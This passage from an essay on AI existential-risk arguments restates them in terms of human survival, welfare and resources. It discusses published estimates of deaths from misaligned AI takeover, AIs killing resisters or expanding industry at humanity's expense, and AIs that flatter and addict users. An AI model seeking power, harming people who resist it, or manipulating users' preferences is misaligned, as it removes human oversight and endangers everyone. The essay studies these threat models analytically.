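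Restating the argument in terms of survival also changes which futures support it. Cappelen and colleagues describe a future in which AIs seize the Earth and leave humans in something like a wildlife refuge. They note that on some definitions this would not fully count as survival, because people's autonomy might be so restricted. In the restated argument it does count as survival, so anyone who fears that future has to argue against it on other grounds.

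The paper's method of estimating risk shows how much this matters. It treats humanity as having four layers of protection: technical barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, people might ban the research, the AIs' goals might keep them from destroying humanity, or people might detect and disable the dangerous ones. Humanity is destroyed only if every layer fails. Someone who gives each layer a 50% chance of working, given that the earlier ones have failed, gets a risk of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. If this person then counts the wildlife refuge as survival, and so raises the third layer's chance of working from 50% to 70%, the risk falls to 3.75%, although the person expects the same future as before.

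### Deaths without a takeover

Arguments that AI threatens human survival also need not assume that powerful AIs turn on people. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) classify events that kill all or almost all humans by who, if anyone, intended to kill. The categories are states, institutions such as companies, individuals, AI systems and nobody. Each event goes in the first category that fits, so the categories cover every case without overlapping. If someone means to kill only part of the population but nearly everyone dies, Critch and Tsimerman count the killing as intentional, much as the law treats a murderer who also kills bystanders.

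In their story of a war between states, robots make countries self-sufficient, so trade declines and governments have less to lose by fighting. Governments hand the defence of their borders to fleets of drones with fixed rules about when to retaliate. One violation triggers an automatic response, which breaks the other side's rules and triggers another. Leaders who try to back down look weak to their own citizens, and the drones keep fighting as people die out.

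In the story about companies, robotics firms come into conflict with their own governments. One firm secretly develops a lethal pathogen and a vaccine for its staff, hoping to bargain with the vaccine. It releases the pathogen, the bargaining fails, and most people die within months. In the story about individuals, people compete online to simulate the worst atrocities they can think of, and a small group with AI assistants comes to want to commit real ones.

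In the remaining story without an AI culprit, nobody intends to kill anyone. Robots win legal rights, do almost all the work and become most of the world's consumers and voters. Solar panels then become a more profitable use of farmland than growing food. Humans have too little money or political power to stop the change, and most of those still alive starve within a few years. People in this story do lose power before they die, but the restated premise can be about the starvation, with the loss of power as one of its causes.

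A survival argument doesn't require a takeover, and in several of these cases it doesn't require AIs with goals of their own. The drones, for example, do roughly what their governments programmed them to do. This makes the argument broader, so the objection that AIs will never seek power doesn't answer it.

The stories are meant only as possibilities, though, and they are weakest where a disaster becomes extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* explains why this step needs its own argument. People are spread across the world and live in very different conditions, and some could adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. Anyone who predicts extinction has to show why efforts to stop the disaster would fail and why nobody would survive it. Critch and Tsimerman's drone war goes from escalation to the deaths of almost everyone in a single sentence. Their starvation story explains more, since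 the loss of farmland is lasting and the machines kill people who violently resist, but it still depends on the whole world giving up farming.

### How many people a takeover would kill

Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) is the most direct attempt to estimate the bridge premise. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimates that if misaligned AIs took over, about 50% of the people then alive would die in expectation, with about a 25% chance of extinction. He calls the post "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative subject. The figures are personal guesses, but he breaks them into parts that others can dispute.

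Greenblatt counts an outcome as extinction only if every human is dead within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. He defines death more loosely, to include changing people without their informed consent in ways they would consider as bad as death, such as rewiring their brains so that they approve of the AI. A writer who wants to keep personal control out of the premise might prefer to exclude such cases. Greenblatt thinks the totals are about the same whether or not it counts as death when an AI copies people's minds into computers without their consent.

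He considers three causes of death. The first is the takeover itself: AIs might kill people to make success more likely or to hold on to power afterwards, and failed attempts along the way could also kill many. These deaths are more likely if the AIs are only somewhat stronger than humanity, because human resistance is then a greater threat to them. The second is industrial expansion, in which AIs build so much so quickly that they boil the oceans or take apart the biosphere for materials. The third is that AIs might want to kill people, perhaps because training that featured humans so heavily left them with strange preferences about humans.

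| Cause | Chance that it kills a large share of people | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| A motive to kill | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | No separate figure, but about 25% of people die in expectation | 5% |

The figures for the takeover itself assume that industrial expansion has not already caused extinction. Adding up the last column gives 24%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average. This adds roughly 25 percentage points, so in expectation about half of all people die.

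Greenblatt's estimate for the takeover itself relies partly on human coups, which usually kill a small fraction of a country's people. Several readers thought this was a poor comparison, because people who stage a coup want a population to rule, or at least need to avoid sanctions, whereas AIs might not need people at all. One reader suggested that AIs could start a nuclear war and rebuild afterwards with robots. Greenblatt answered that a large nuclear exchange would probably kill well under half of humanity, and that mass killing could be a bad strategy for an AI that was steadily gaining power anyway, because it might provoke a stronger response. Both arguments depend on how strong the AIs would be when they act, since an AI barely strong enough to win would have more reason to kill than one that was certain to win.

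### Why a very small motive might save people

Greenblatt estimates that industrial expansion is the most likely cause of extinction, and he thinks it would kill everyone if the AIs had no motive at all to keep people alive. He puts the chance of extinction at only 15% because saving people would delay the AIs so little. An AI could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, pause to move people into them, and then resume expanding. He thinks this would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

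For a patient AI that plans to use the resources of many galaxies, most of the loss would come from that delay, since some distant galaxies would move out of reach in the meantime. Greenblatt estimates this loss at well under a billionth of everything the AI could eventually use. The AI would lose more by leaving the Earth itself intact, but probably still less than a billionth. So an AI that cared only slightly about human survival might still keep humans alive.

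He gives about an 85% chance that AIs would have some motive of this size. It could come from the AIs' own preferences or from trade. He has in mind trade with others who would like humans to survive, such as aliens the AIs might meet later, rather than with humans, who by then would have nothing to offer. He also includes acausal trade, in which parties who can't communicate each do something the other wants because they predict that the other will do the same. He guessed that 60% of his optimism came from trade and 40% from the AIs' own preferences.

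Small motives could still fail to save people. Greenblatt describes three ways this might happen:

- The AIs are impatient, so that even a month's delay seems expensive to them.
- Several AIs are racing one another to expand, and any that stopped to protect people would fall behind.
- Saving people is such a low priority that the AIs never get around to it, as people rarely get around to their own cheapest and least important wishes.

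He puts the chance of such a failure at about 20%, which leaves roughly a 70% chance (0.85 × 0.80) that small motives exist and are enough. Failure would be somewhat less likely if the AIs had larger motives, which he thinks is about 30% likely, or if they had no wish to expand quickly. He later became less optimistic, and in a comment on the post he put the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity at about 35% and the chance of something like extinction at about 25%. If the extinction figures for the other causes stayed the same, the total chance of extinction given a takeover would be about a third.

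### Replies about small motives

A reader of the post objected that caring slightly about something does not mean spending a small fraction of one's resources on it. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI might mildly prefer a world with humans in it but prefer an extra galaxy more, and even a billionth of the reachable galaxies may be at least one galaxy. Another reader added that the AI might care slightly about a vast number of other things, all with as good a claim on its resources.

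Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which an AI would give up a billionth of its resources for people even after learning how much it had. He thinks this kind is fairly natural. Most people would not kill an alien species to gain one more galaxy, partly because they respect creatures that already exist and want to go on living. The reader thought that humans were a poor guide to AIs trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns whatever behaviour earns reward. They disagree about the form of AIs' preferences as much as about their strength. An AI that cares only about how matter ends up arranged has no special reason to spare the people who are using some of it.

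Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AIs would care about people even slightly. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online material for their book, they also argue that slight caring would rarely help. Suppose an AI did have a small preference for "free people getting what they want". Its other preferences might distort this one, just as people who want to conserve nature might still remove mosquitoes that kill children. The AI might edit humans to suit its own taste. It might keep them apart so that they can't hurt one another, hold them forever to the values of the 2020s, or decide that nematodes, the most numerous animals, are people too and build a paradise for them. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations and expect the actual outcome to be stranger.

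In most of these examples, humans or some altered version of them are still alive, though the future is bad. The list is a persuasive argument that a small motive would not lead to a good future, but a much weaker argument that it would not keep people alive, because survival requires far less than flourishing. The nematode paradise may leave no humans, and in another example the AI grants wishes so freely that someone wishes humanity out of existence, but an AI that confines people to a small habitable world has not killed them. Defending the survival version therefore requires Yudkowsky and Soares's other claim, that AIs would probably not care at all.

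In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky attacks the idea that AIs would spare humans because both sides could gain from trade. The economist David Ricardo showed that two parties can benefit from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. This does not guarantee that the weaker party's work is worth more than the land it lives on, and Yudkowsky points to horses that went to glue factories after cars arrived. This is a strong reply to anyone who expects AIs to keep humans alive for their work, but the trade Greenblatt describes is with third parties who want humans to survive.

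A reader raised a better objection to Greenblatt by asking what those third parties would trade for. Some might want humans living freely on their own planet, but others might be satisfied with stored copies or an attractive zoo. The reader thought the best offer was very unlikely to match what living people want. Greenblatt thought it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something as bad for people as death. Nobody has evidence about whether such bidders exist or what they would want, so the trade argument is the most speculative part of the estimate.

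### Whether deaths would cluster at the extremes

An expected death toll of 50% could mean that half of humanity is sure to die, or that there is an even chance that everyone dies or nobody does. The difference matters for a survival argument because only the second case includes a large chance of extinction. In Greenblatt's figures, about half of the expected deaths come from extinction and the rest from futures in which some people survive.

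John Clark Levin, responding to Greenblatt, expects outcomes much closer to the extremes. He argues that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back. Unless an AI had already made resistance impossible, it would face serious opposition and either lose or have a reason to kill everyone. Levin also compares humanity's defences with a hospital system in a pandemic, which keeps deaths low until it is overwhelmed and then fails quickly. He makes a similar comparison with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Few kill around half the passengers, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles would do that.

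Levin estimates a 29% chance that superintelligence leads to human extinction or leaves only a tiny fraction of people alive in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These estimates include futures with no takeover. If there is a takeover, Levin expects about 89% of people to die.

The argument from resistance is the strongest of these, because it gives AIs a motive that depends on people's own behaviour. It applies less well to an AI too powerful to be threatened by resistance, which is also the kind of AI that could most easily provide Greenblatt's shelters. The airliner comparison supports the claim that intermediate outcomes are rare, but it can't show which extreme is more likely. That depends on whether the AIs would have any reason to keep people alive.

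### What the change does to the probability

Carlsmith's six-premise argument can show how much a risk estimate might fall if the argument is restated as a threat to human survival. This table gives Carlsmith's original probability for each premise, assuming the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building powerful, planning AIs becomes feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
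| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. AIs that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed AIs seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

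To get a survival version, a writer first rewrites premise 5 as a claim about AIs taking over, so that the argument no longer depends on what kind of power humans had. Premise 6 then becomes "the takeover causes human extinction". With Greenblatt's 25% in place of Carlsmith's 95%, the calculation is:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.25 ≈ 0.0135

The total falls from about 5% to about 1.4%. Carlsmith's premise 6 barely lowered the estimate, because almost any permanent disempowerment of humanity seemed catastrophic enough. The premise that replaces it is a prediction about what AIs would do with their power, and on these numbers it removes almost three quarters of the risk.

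The calculation is only illustrative, because Carlsmith and Greenblatt did not have exactly the same event in mind, and someone who accepted Carlsmith's first five premises might disagree with Greenblatt about extinction. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. Reducing 10% in the same proportion gives about 2.6%.

The result depends heavily on what replaces premise 6. With Greenblatt's 50% for expected deaths, any particular person alive at the time has a 2.7% chance of dying in this way. With Levin's 89%, that chance is 4.8%, almost as high as Carlsmith's original total. A writer who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares would put the last premise close to 100%, so dropping control from the argument would not lower the total.

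Greenblatt says that learning whether extinction is 10% or 90% likely after a takeover probably shouldn't change anyone's actions much, because a takeover would disempower humans and probably make the future much worse either way. That is reasonable for someone who already counts those outcomes as catastrophes. But someone who turned to the survival version because they doubted the importance of disempowerment can't count disempowerment as part of the harm. Unless they have another reason to think the future would be worse, the expected harm they are worried about is nine times as great if extinction is 90% likely as if it is 10% likely.

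### Christiano's separate figures

Paul Christiano avoided this mixing in 2023 by giving separate probabilities for takeover, mass death and a ruined future. The probabilities are one person's guesses, and he warned that they might change from one day to the next.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| Most humans die within ten years of AI that makes human labour obsolete | 20% |
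| – because of a takeover | 11% |
| – for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly ruins its future within the same ten years | 46% |

The takeover figure includes a 15% chance that AIs built by humans take over and a 7% chance that later AIs, built by other AIs, do so. Dividing 11% by 22% shows that Christiano expected most humans to die in about half of all takeovers. This is close to Greenblatt's expected death toll, although Christiano estimated the chance that most humans die, while Greenblatt averaged over every possible number of deaths.

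Almost half of the probability Christiano gives to mass death comes from scenarios without an AI takeover. This supports including wars and pandemics of the kind Critch and Tsimerman describe in a survival argument. AI would cause some of these deaths only indirectly. Christiano had in mind rapid technological change, followed soon afterwards by something else that kills people. He wouldn't call that dying "from AI", but he wasn't sure that most people would find the distinction comforting. A survival argument that includes such deaths needs to claim only that advanced AI makes them more likely.

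Christiano puts the probability of a ruined future at 46%, of which mass death accounts for 20 percentage points. Takeovers that leave most people alive account for another 11, and the remaining 15 come from other ways to ruin the future, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments. Someone with Christiano's views who adopted the survival version of the argument would therefore leave out more than half of the risk that worried them. The omitted futures might still be catastrophes, but the argument that they are would have to rest on a loss other than mass death.

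### What surveys ask

Surveys of AI researchers are a poor check on these individual guesses because their questions usually combine the two harms that a survival version is meant to separate. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, some respondents estimated how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5%. Others estimated how likely *human inability to control future advanced AI systems* was to cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10%.

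These answers are inconsistent, because an inability to control AI is one way AI could cause the outcome, so it can't be more likely to do so than AI in general. Mentioning a specific cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. Some respondents may also have taken the inability to control AI as given and estimated only what would follow from it. But the difference may be less meaningful than it seems. Different people answered the two questions, and respondents tend to choose round numbers, so a small change in opinion could move a median from 5% to 10%. AI Impacts had found the same two medians in its 2022 survey.

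"Control" in the second question means control over AI systems, so the higher figure isn't evidence that researchers think humanity has been steering its future. Neither figure measures the chance that AI will kill everyone, because a respondent who expected humans to survive under permanent AI rule could have given a high answer to both questions. Cappelen and colleagues cite work by Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts survey, as an estimate of the risk of extinction from AI, but that reading is too narrow for these questions, which also cover disempowerment. A 2026 survey of AI safety leaders also asks about extinction and disempowerment together, so it doesn't give a separate estimate for extinction either.

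## Restating the argument as a threat to human welfare

In many of the futures that a survival version leaves out, people stay alive but live badly. A welfare version is about those futures. Welfare means how well people's lives go for the people living them, and the argument can be as short as this:

1. Advanced AI will transform the economies, states and cultures that people depend on.
2. Because of this, most people's lives will go much worse than people's lives did before, and this will never change back.
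3. A permanent fall in welfare of that size is an existential catastrophe.

These premises can be true even if humans have never controlled the future, so the no-prior-control objection does not apply. People have always had better or worse lives, so they have welfare to lose.

Premise 2 is close to Garfinkel's second replacement for "losing control of our future", in which future people are unusually dissatisfied with the world. Garfinkel equates this with people's preferences going unfulfilled to an unusually large degree. The two usually go together, but a woman whose friends secretly despise her may be satisfied even though her strong preference for real friends is unfulfilled. A writer has to choose between dissatisfaction and unfulfilled preferences, because AI systems might be good at keeping people satisfied without giving them what they want.

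The word "unusually" also needs a baseline. Suppose people would become twice as well off over the next century without AI, but would stay as well off as they are now with it. They would be no worse off than in the past, but only half as well off as they would have been without AI. This second kind of loss is harder to prove, because we have evidence about the past but can't observe the century without AI.

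### How welfare changed when nobody was steering

The spread of farming is the objector's main example of an unchosen change. Much of the evidence about its effect on health comes from the heights of skeletons, because children who are ill or underfed tend to become shorter adults. Older studies found that early farmers in western Europe and the eastern Mediterranean were about 10 cm shorter than the hunter-gatherers before them. But farmers largely replaced Europe's hunter-gatherers, so the two groups also differed genetically. Genes explain about 80% of the variation in height within many modern populations.

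Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, tried to separate these causes by studying bones and DNA from the same 167 prehistoric Europeans. They predicted each person's height from genetic variants that affect height today, then compared it with the height estimated from the bones. Relative to these predictions, people from the Neolithic, the period of the first farmers, were on average 3.82 cm shorter than people from before farming. If there were no real difference, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 4% of the time. Also adjusting for differences in ancestry reduced the gap to 2.82 cm and raised the probability to 12%. Only 23 of the skeletons came from before the Neolithic, so neither estimate of the gap is precise.

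A later study of thigh bones from 659 people, *Effects of ancestry, agriculture, and lactase persistence* (2025), casts more doubt on the older picture. It found that Neolithic people were only modestly shorter than the people before them, and that the difference was at least partly genetic. Farming may also have been blamed for an earlier change. According to the review *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans*, people in many regions became smaller before they took up agriculture.

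But there is evidence besides height. Marciniak and colleagues note that porous patches on the skull and defects in tooth enamel, which childhood illness or malnutrition can cause, tend to be more common in the earliest farming communities. On balance, farming probably did damage people's health in many places, but less than Diamond suggested when he called it the worst mistake in human history.

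Later inventions did not reliably make people healthier either. Researchers compiled the heights of 18,457 adults from 783 sites in Europe and Asia over 7,000 years. They found that better technology went with denser populations but not with taller people, according to Anthropology.net's *Ancient Human Height Didn't Track Technology* (2026). New crops and irrigation may have fed more people without feeding each person better. Avi Blizovsky (2026) reports on the Israeli science site Hayadan that average height fell in most regions from the early Middle Ages to the late nineteenth century.

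Unplanned changes have also improved people's lives. Between 7,000 and 2,000 years ago, people grew taller and heavier in some regions where they had evolved the ability to digest milk as adults, according to Western University's *Milk consumption increased ancient human body size finds study* (2023). Global average life expectancy at birth rose from a little over 30 years in 1900 to more than 70 today. Doctors, engineers and governments deliberately brought about much of that gain, for example through vaccination and clean water, but nobody chose the industrial growth that helped pay for it.

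Early farmers could become less healthy without anyone losing control of the future, so people can suffer the harm in premise 2 even if the objector is right about history. But changes that nobody steered also helped people live longer, so a lack of steering is not in itself a reason to expect worse lives. A welfare version of the argument needs a specific reason to think that AI will make people's lives worse. It also needs a reason to think the damage will last, since the descendants of early farmers eventually more than regained whatever health their ancestors had lost.

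### Rewriting *Gradual Disempowerment* in terms of preferences

*Gradual Disempowerment* offers such a reason, and it is easy to rewrite because Kulveit and his co-authors already define alignment by what people want. Using only satisfied preferences, their argument becomes:

1. Economies, states and cultures now satisfy many of people's preferences.
2. They do so largely because they need people's work and cooperation.
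3. AI will do the work instead, so these systems will no longer need people.
4. So they will satisfy far fewer of people's preferences.

The political part of the argument fits these steps well. Kulveit and his co-authors argue that needing workers, taxpayers and soldiers gave governments reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security forces, and those people can refuse orders. A government with automated industry and automated police would have less reason to keep its citizens educated, healthy or even alive.

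As in the coffee example, the economic part of the argument is that people without wages could no longer pay for what they want. The cultural part is that an ideology could survive however much it harmed people, if AIs kept spreading it. In the past, an ideology that ruined its followers died out with them.

The paper's claim that problems in one system make others worse also survives this restatement. If AI took people's jobs and they lived on state payments, they would depend on the state for food and housing as well as law and order. A state that stopped serving them could then do much more damage.

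Step 2 is less secure. For most of the last 7,000 years, landowners and rulers depended completely on human labour, yet most people were poor. Slave owners needed their slaves' work but satisfied few of the slaves' preferences. Being needed gave people some protection against being left to starve, but it did not guarantee them good lives.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agrees emphatically with the paper's conclusion, but he makes a similar point in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He writes that today's systems are often terrible at satisfying people's preferences, and that people do well anyway because there is so much surplus. He adds that dictators have still had to keep people alive and able to work and fight.

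People can also do well without being needed. Retired people receive pensions and medical care although no employer needs them. Their savings, votes and younger relatives who care about them help protect them. Step 4 therefore requires these protections to weaken too. Kulveit and his co-authors argue that voting would become less effective, so influence still matters in the argument, as a cause of welfare. The objection still fails, because pensioners' votes can protect their pensions whether or not anyone steers civilisation.

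The paper's main real-world example is the rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on its citizens. This is better evidence that people lose political influence than that they live badly. Qatar's citizens have little say over their government, but they are among the richest people in the world. A defender of step 4 could answer that rentier states still need some people's loyalty. Kulveit and his co-authors say that such states use their wealth to keep the support of groups like the army, and a ruler with an automated army would not need that support.

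The argument can't be restated as a threat to welfare in the paper's milder scenarios, which it calls relative disempowerment. In the political scenario, people get less crime, less petty corruption and more efficient public services, but can no longer affect how they are governed. In the cultural one, human art flourishes but becomes marginal. The paper compares this with Indigenous artists in North America, who use modern tools to make more elaborate traditional work while their cultures remain marginal within modern states. It concedes that this outcome is "not obviously bad in and of itself". In the economic scenario, it accepts that people's quality of life might never fall below today's level.

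All three scenarios could be better than the present if judged only by what people get. If the rewritten argument doesn't count losing influence as a harm, it can support only the paper's severe scenarios, such as one in which AI companies outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities. To include the milder scenarios, a writer would have to argue that people want influence for its own sake.

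### Davidson on handing decisions to AI

Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies AI risk, questions whether losing influence would be bad. In his rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he complains that the paper seems throughout to treat handing decisions to AI as a bad outcome. He writes that humans are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that well-aligned AI could be much better in all these respects. He compares leaving big decisions to humans with leaving them to a ten-year-old. He judges decisions by whether they are good for people, or are what people would have wanted.

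The welfare version uses the same standard, so anyone who adopts it cannot object to the handover itself. For example, if AI negotiators prevented a war that human diplomats would have blundered into, people would be better off. The argument has to show that the AIs' decisions would be bad for people, and Davidson thinks this is hard to do if the AIs are well aligned.

He finds gradual disempowerment most convincing when it depends on misaligned AI or ends with a few people holding nearly all the power. He guesses that *all* humans losing their power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. This is a good reply to the claim that humanity as a whole will be disempowered, but it is less reassuring about welfare. If a few hundred owners and officials controlled the AIs and had no use for anyone else, humanity would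 not have lost power to machines, but most people's lives could still go much worse.

Kulveit replied that Davidson needed to be clear about whom the AIs would be aligned to. A government's AIs might serve the government as an institution, leaving even senior officials to rubber-stamp the AIs' decisions. Davidson asked why such an AI wouldn't pursue the state's formal goals, such as protecting its people. It might, but states have other goals too, and an AI that put military strength first could serve the state faithfully while leaving its citizens poor.

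Davidson also expects that people would have time to respond, because the problem would develop gradually. This is more plausible for welfare than for influence, since people notice when they are hungry, but noticing helps only if they can still act. Mowshowitz thinks a good future without human control is possible but extremely hard to arrange, especially if people lose control by accident. He and Davidson differ mainly in their predictions about whether the systems making the decisions would keep serving people who could no longer overrule them.

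### Healthy, rich and content people who decide nothing

Suppose Davidson is right about the results. AIs keep everyone healthy, rich and content all their lives. They also decide everything, from the laws to where each person lives, what work they do and whom they marry, and nobody can overrule them. The AIs have not changed what anyone wants. *Gradual Disempowerment* uses a harsher image, of humans as cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. Unlike the people in this case, cattle on industrial farms often suffer.

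Whether they have lost anything depends on what makes a life go well. Philosophers usually distinguish three kinds of theory, based on pleasure, on satisfied preferences, or on a list of goods that are valuable whether or not people enjoy or want them. Some versions of each of the last two give weight to who decides, and others don't.

| What makes a life go well | What people lose in this case | Could it be a catastrophe? |
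|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Nothing | No |
| Satisfied preferences, but only about results | Nothing | No |
| Satisfied preferences, including about who decides | The choices they wanted to make for themselves | Yes, if those preferences are strong enough |
| A list of goods such as health, knowledge and friendship | Nothing, if the AIs provide everything on the list | No |
| The same list with autonomy added | Autonomy | Yes, if autonomy matters enough |

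Someone who thinks only pleasure matters should welcome this future. Kulveit and his co-authors also imagine an abundance of drugs that make it easy to stay in pleasurable states. The same person should welcome even a future in which people spend their lives on these drugs, as long as they have enough to eat. Many philosophers take cases like this as evidence that a good life needs more than pleasure.

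On the preference theory, how much people lose when AIs decide for them depends on exactly what they want. A man may want to be a carpenter and also want to choose his own trade. If the AIs make him a carpenter, they satisfy the first preference but not the second, whereas someone who cares only about being a carpenter loses nothing.

Even where the table has a "yes", the case is a catastrophe only if the loss outweighs the gains. These people have escaped poverty and most disease, and someone who counts autonomy as one good among many could reasonably conclude that they are better off than people today. To call their future a catastrophe, a writer has to claim that a life without one's own choices, even a healthier and richer one, is much worse than an ordinary modern life.

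In the rows with a "yes", the welfare version brings control back into the premise that states the harm. But this is personal control, and people already have some of it. Most adults choose their friends, and many choose their work and whom they marry. People who have little freedom now, such as those in forced labour, would have less to lose. The objection is about collective steering, so it does not apply.

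Appealing to people's preferences does not bring collective steering back into the argument in the same way. Suppose people also want humanity to choose its long-run direction. If the objector is right that humanity has never done so, leaving that preference unsatisfied under AI rule would not make anyone worse off than before. But AI rule would frustrate a weaker preference, that humans and not machines should run human affairs, which has always been satisfied, however badly humans have run them. It is less clear that this would lower anyone's welfare, because some philosophers count only preferences about a person's own life toward that person's welfare.

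Davidson's argument also makes the case harder to set up. AIs that were good at satisfying preferences would notice that the carpenter wanted to choose his own trade, and would let him. So on the preference theory, the contented humans suffer a loss only if the AIs serve them well in nearly every way but ignore what they want to decide for themselves. If the humans don't mind who decides, then on this theory nothing is wrong with their lives. Someone who still thinks something is wrong must appeal to a list of goods that includes autonomy.

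### Preferences that AI has changed

The AIs in that case left people's preferences alone, but real AIs might not. Suppose a woman wants ten things and has six of them. An AI persuades her to want only four of the ten, and she ends up with just those four. The share of her preferences that are satisfied rises from 60% to 100%, although she has two fewer of the things she originally wanted.

If only her new preferences count, the AI has improved her life, and AIs could never harm people by making them want less. If her old preferences count, an adult who has lost interest in childhood ambitions may be worse off for having grown up. A writer could instead exclude preferences that come from manipulation, but would then have to explain how manipulation differs from ordinary persuasion. The natural answer is that manipulation bypasses a person's own judgement, but that answer relies on personal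 control again.

Kulveit and his co-authors discuss this problem in a footnote. They accept that culture shapes what people want, and that the modern Western idea of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible in many earlier cultures. They answer that one can still study how different cultures affect human welfare. That is true, but such a study requires a measure of welfare other than whether people get what they want, which their definition of alignment does not provide.

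Kulveit and Davidson also disagree about how far AI would change people's preferences. Davidson argues that if humans keep most of the money, they will decide what kind of culture is worth producing. He says people who consumed harmful AI content would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy those who were flourishing. Kulveit thinks this relies too much on economics, which usually takes consumers' preferences as given, whereas culture largely creates them. He points out that anonymous social media accounts run by people with almost no money can already influence very rich users. Davidson replies that humans would still own the AIs that made the culture.

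A reader of Davidson's notes added a comparison with the court of Louis XVI, which read Voltaire even though he was hostile to it. The reader suggested that the courtiers might have preferred an equally witty writer who flattered them, but that there were too few. AI could make engaging writing cheap for every side. Even if supporters of human rule paid for only 1% of the AIs producing content, their material might be about as engaging as the rest, and people might prefer it because it took their side.

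This gives some reason to doubt that AIs could easily talk people into giving up power. But people's taste for flattery could also harm them. Trying to make the best case for gradual disempowerment, Davidson imagines companies selling AIs that subtly flatter and addict users, who gradually stop caring whether the AIs tell them the truth. These users might be healthy, and they would be getting what they had come to want. Anyone who thinks their lives have gone worse has to defend judging those lives by preferences the users no longer have, or by a good they no longer care about.

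## Restating it as a loss of income, property and personal influence

Income and property are easier to measure than welfare, and nobody gains any just because an AI has persuaded them to want less. A resource version of the argument makes them the thing people lose:

1. AI systems will do nearly all valuable work, and do it more cheaply than people can.
2. Most people will then have too little income, property or bargaining power to secure what they need.
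3. People will never recover from this position, and it will be an existential catastrophe.

"Secure" is a stronger word than "get". A pet dog gets food and shelter, but it couldn't provide them for itself if its owner lost interest. Premise 2 is true of people who go hungry, and also of people who live comfortably on someone else's goodwill, as the dog does. Both groups have suffered much of what Bales calls incapacitation. The second group may not have lost any welfare yet, but they no longer have protection against losing it.

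### The most powerful people and *The Matrix*

The nearest of Garfinkel's three replacements is that even the most powerful individuals have unusually little influence over their own lives and the world around them. The words "even the most powerful" make this much harder to satisfy than premise 2. If a thousand people owned every data centre and everyone else lived on their charity, those thousand might have more influence than anyone in history. Garfinkel's version would then be false, although premise 2 would be true of nearly everybody.

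Garfinkel's comparison with *The Matrix* applies to resources as well as control. Most of the film's humans have jobs and homes in a simulated city. Outside the simulation they own nothing, and they can't bargain with the machines because they don't know the machines exist. Hunter-gatherers had few possessions, but they had tools, skills and usually some land that could feed them. The film is a poor guide in one respect, because its machines use human bodies for power and so have a reason to keep people alive. The people in premise 2 may be of no use to whoever controls the food and energy.

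### Relative and absolute disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* reports that pay for labour has made up about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70%. So in the economy that AI would disrupt, people do much of the producing and their wants drive most of the demand.

The first figure, labour's share, changes over time. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) cites US Bureau of Labor Statistics data in which it fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) cites a newer figure of 54.1% from the same agency, which may use a different definition. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that further automation would lower labour's share but raise average wages.

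Kulveit and his co-authors distinguish two ways people could lose economic power. In one, relative disempowerment, people keep or even increase their wealth through shares, state payments or a basic income, but AI's part of the economy grows much faster. Almost all economic activity might eventually serve AI operations, such as computing centres running calculations that no human understands or wants.

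In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich. AIs might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Businesses might also stop making resource-intensive goods for humans because other customers pay better. Prices would rise first, and later some necessities might not be for sale at all. Other things could stay cheap throughout, so a family that can't heat its home might still have unlimited entertainment.

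Only absolute disempowerment makes premise 2 true straight away. People who are only relatively disempowered can still buy what they need, as long as their property is safe and prices stay affordable.

### How small a share people could live on

Whether a falling share makes people poorer depends on how much the economy grows. Suppose humans receive all of today's income, and output then grows 100-fold. If the human share falls from 100% to 2%, human income doubles. If it falls to 0.5%, human income halves. Let s be the human share after the change, and g the factor by which output has grown. Then:

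human income after ÷ human income before = s × g

People as a whole are richer if their share of output (s) times the factor by which output has grown (g) is greater than 1. For income per person to rise, s × g must exceed the factor by which the population has grown. Wages start at about 60% of output, so after 100-fold growth total wages are unchanged if their share has fallen to 0.6%.

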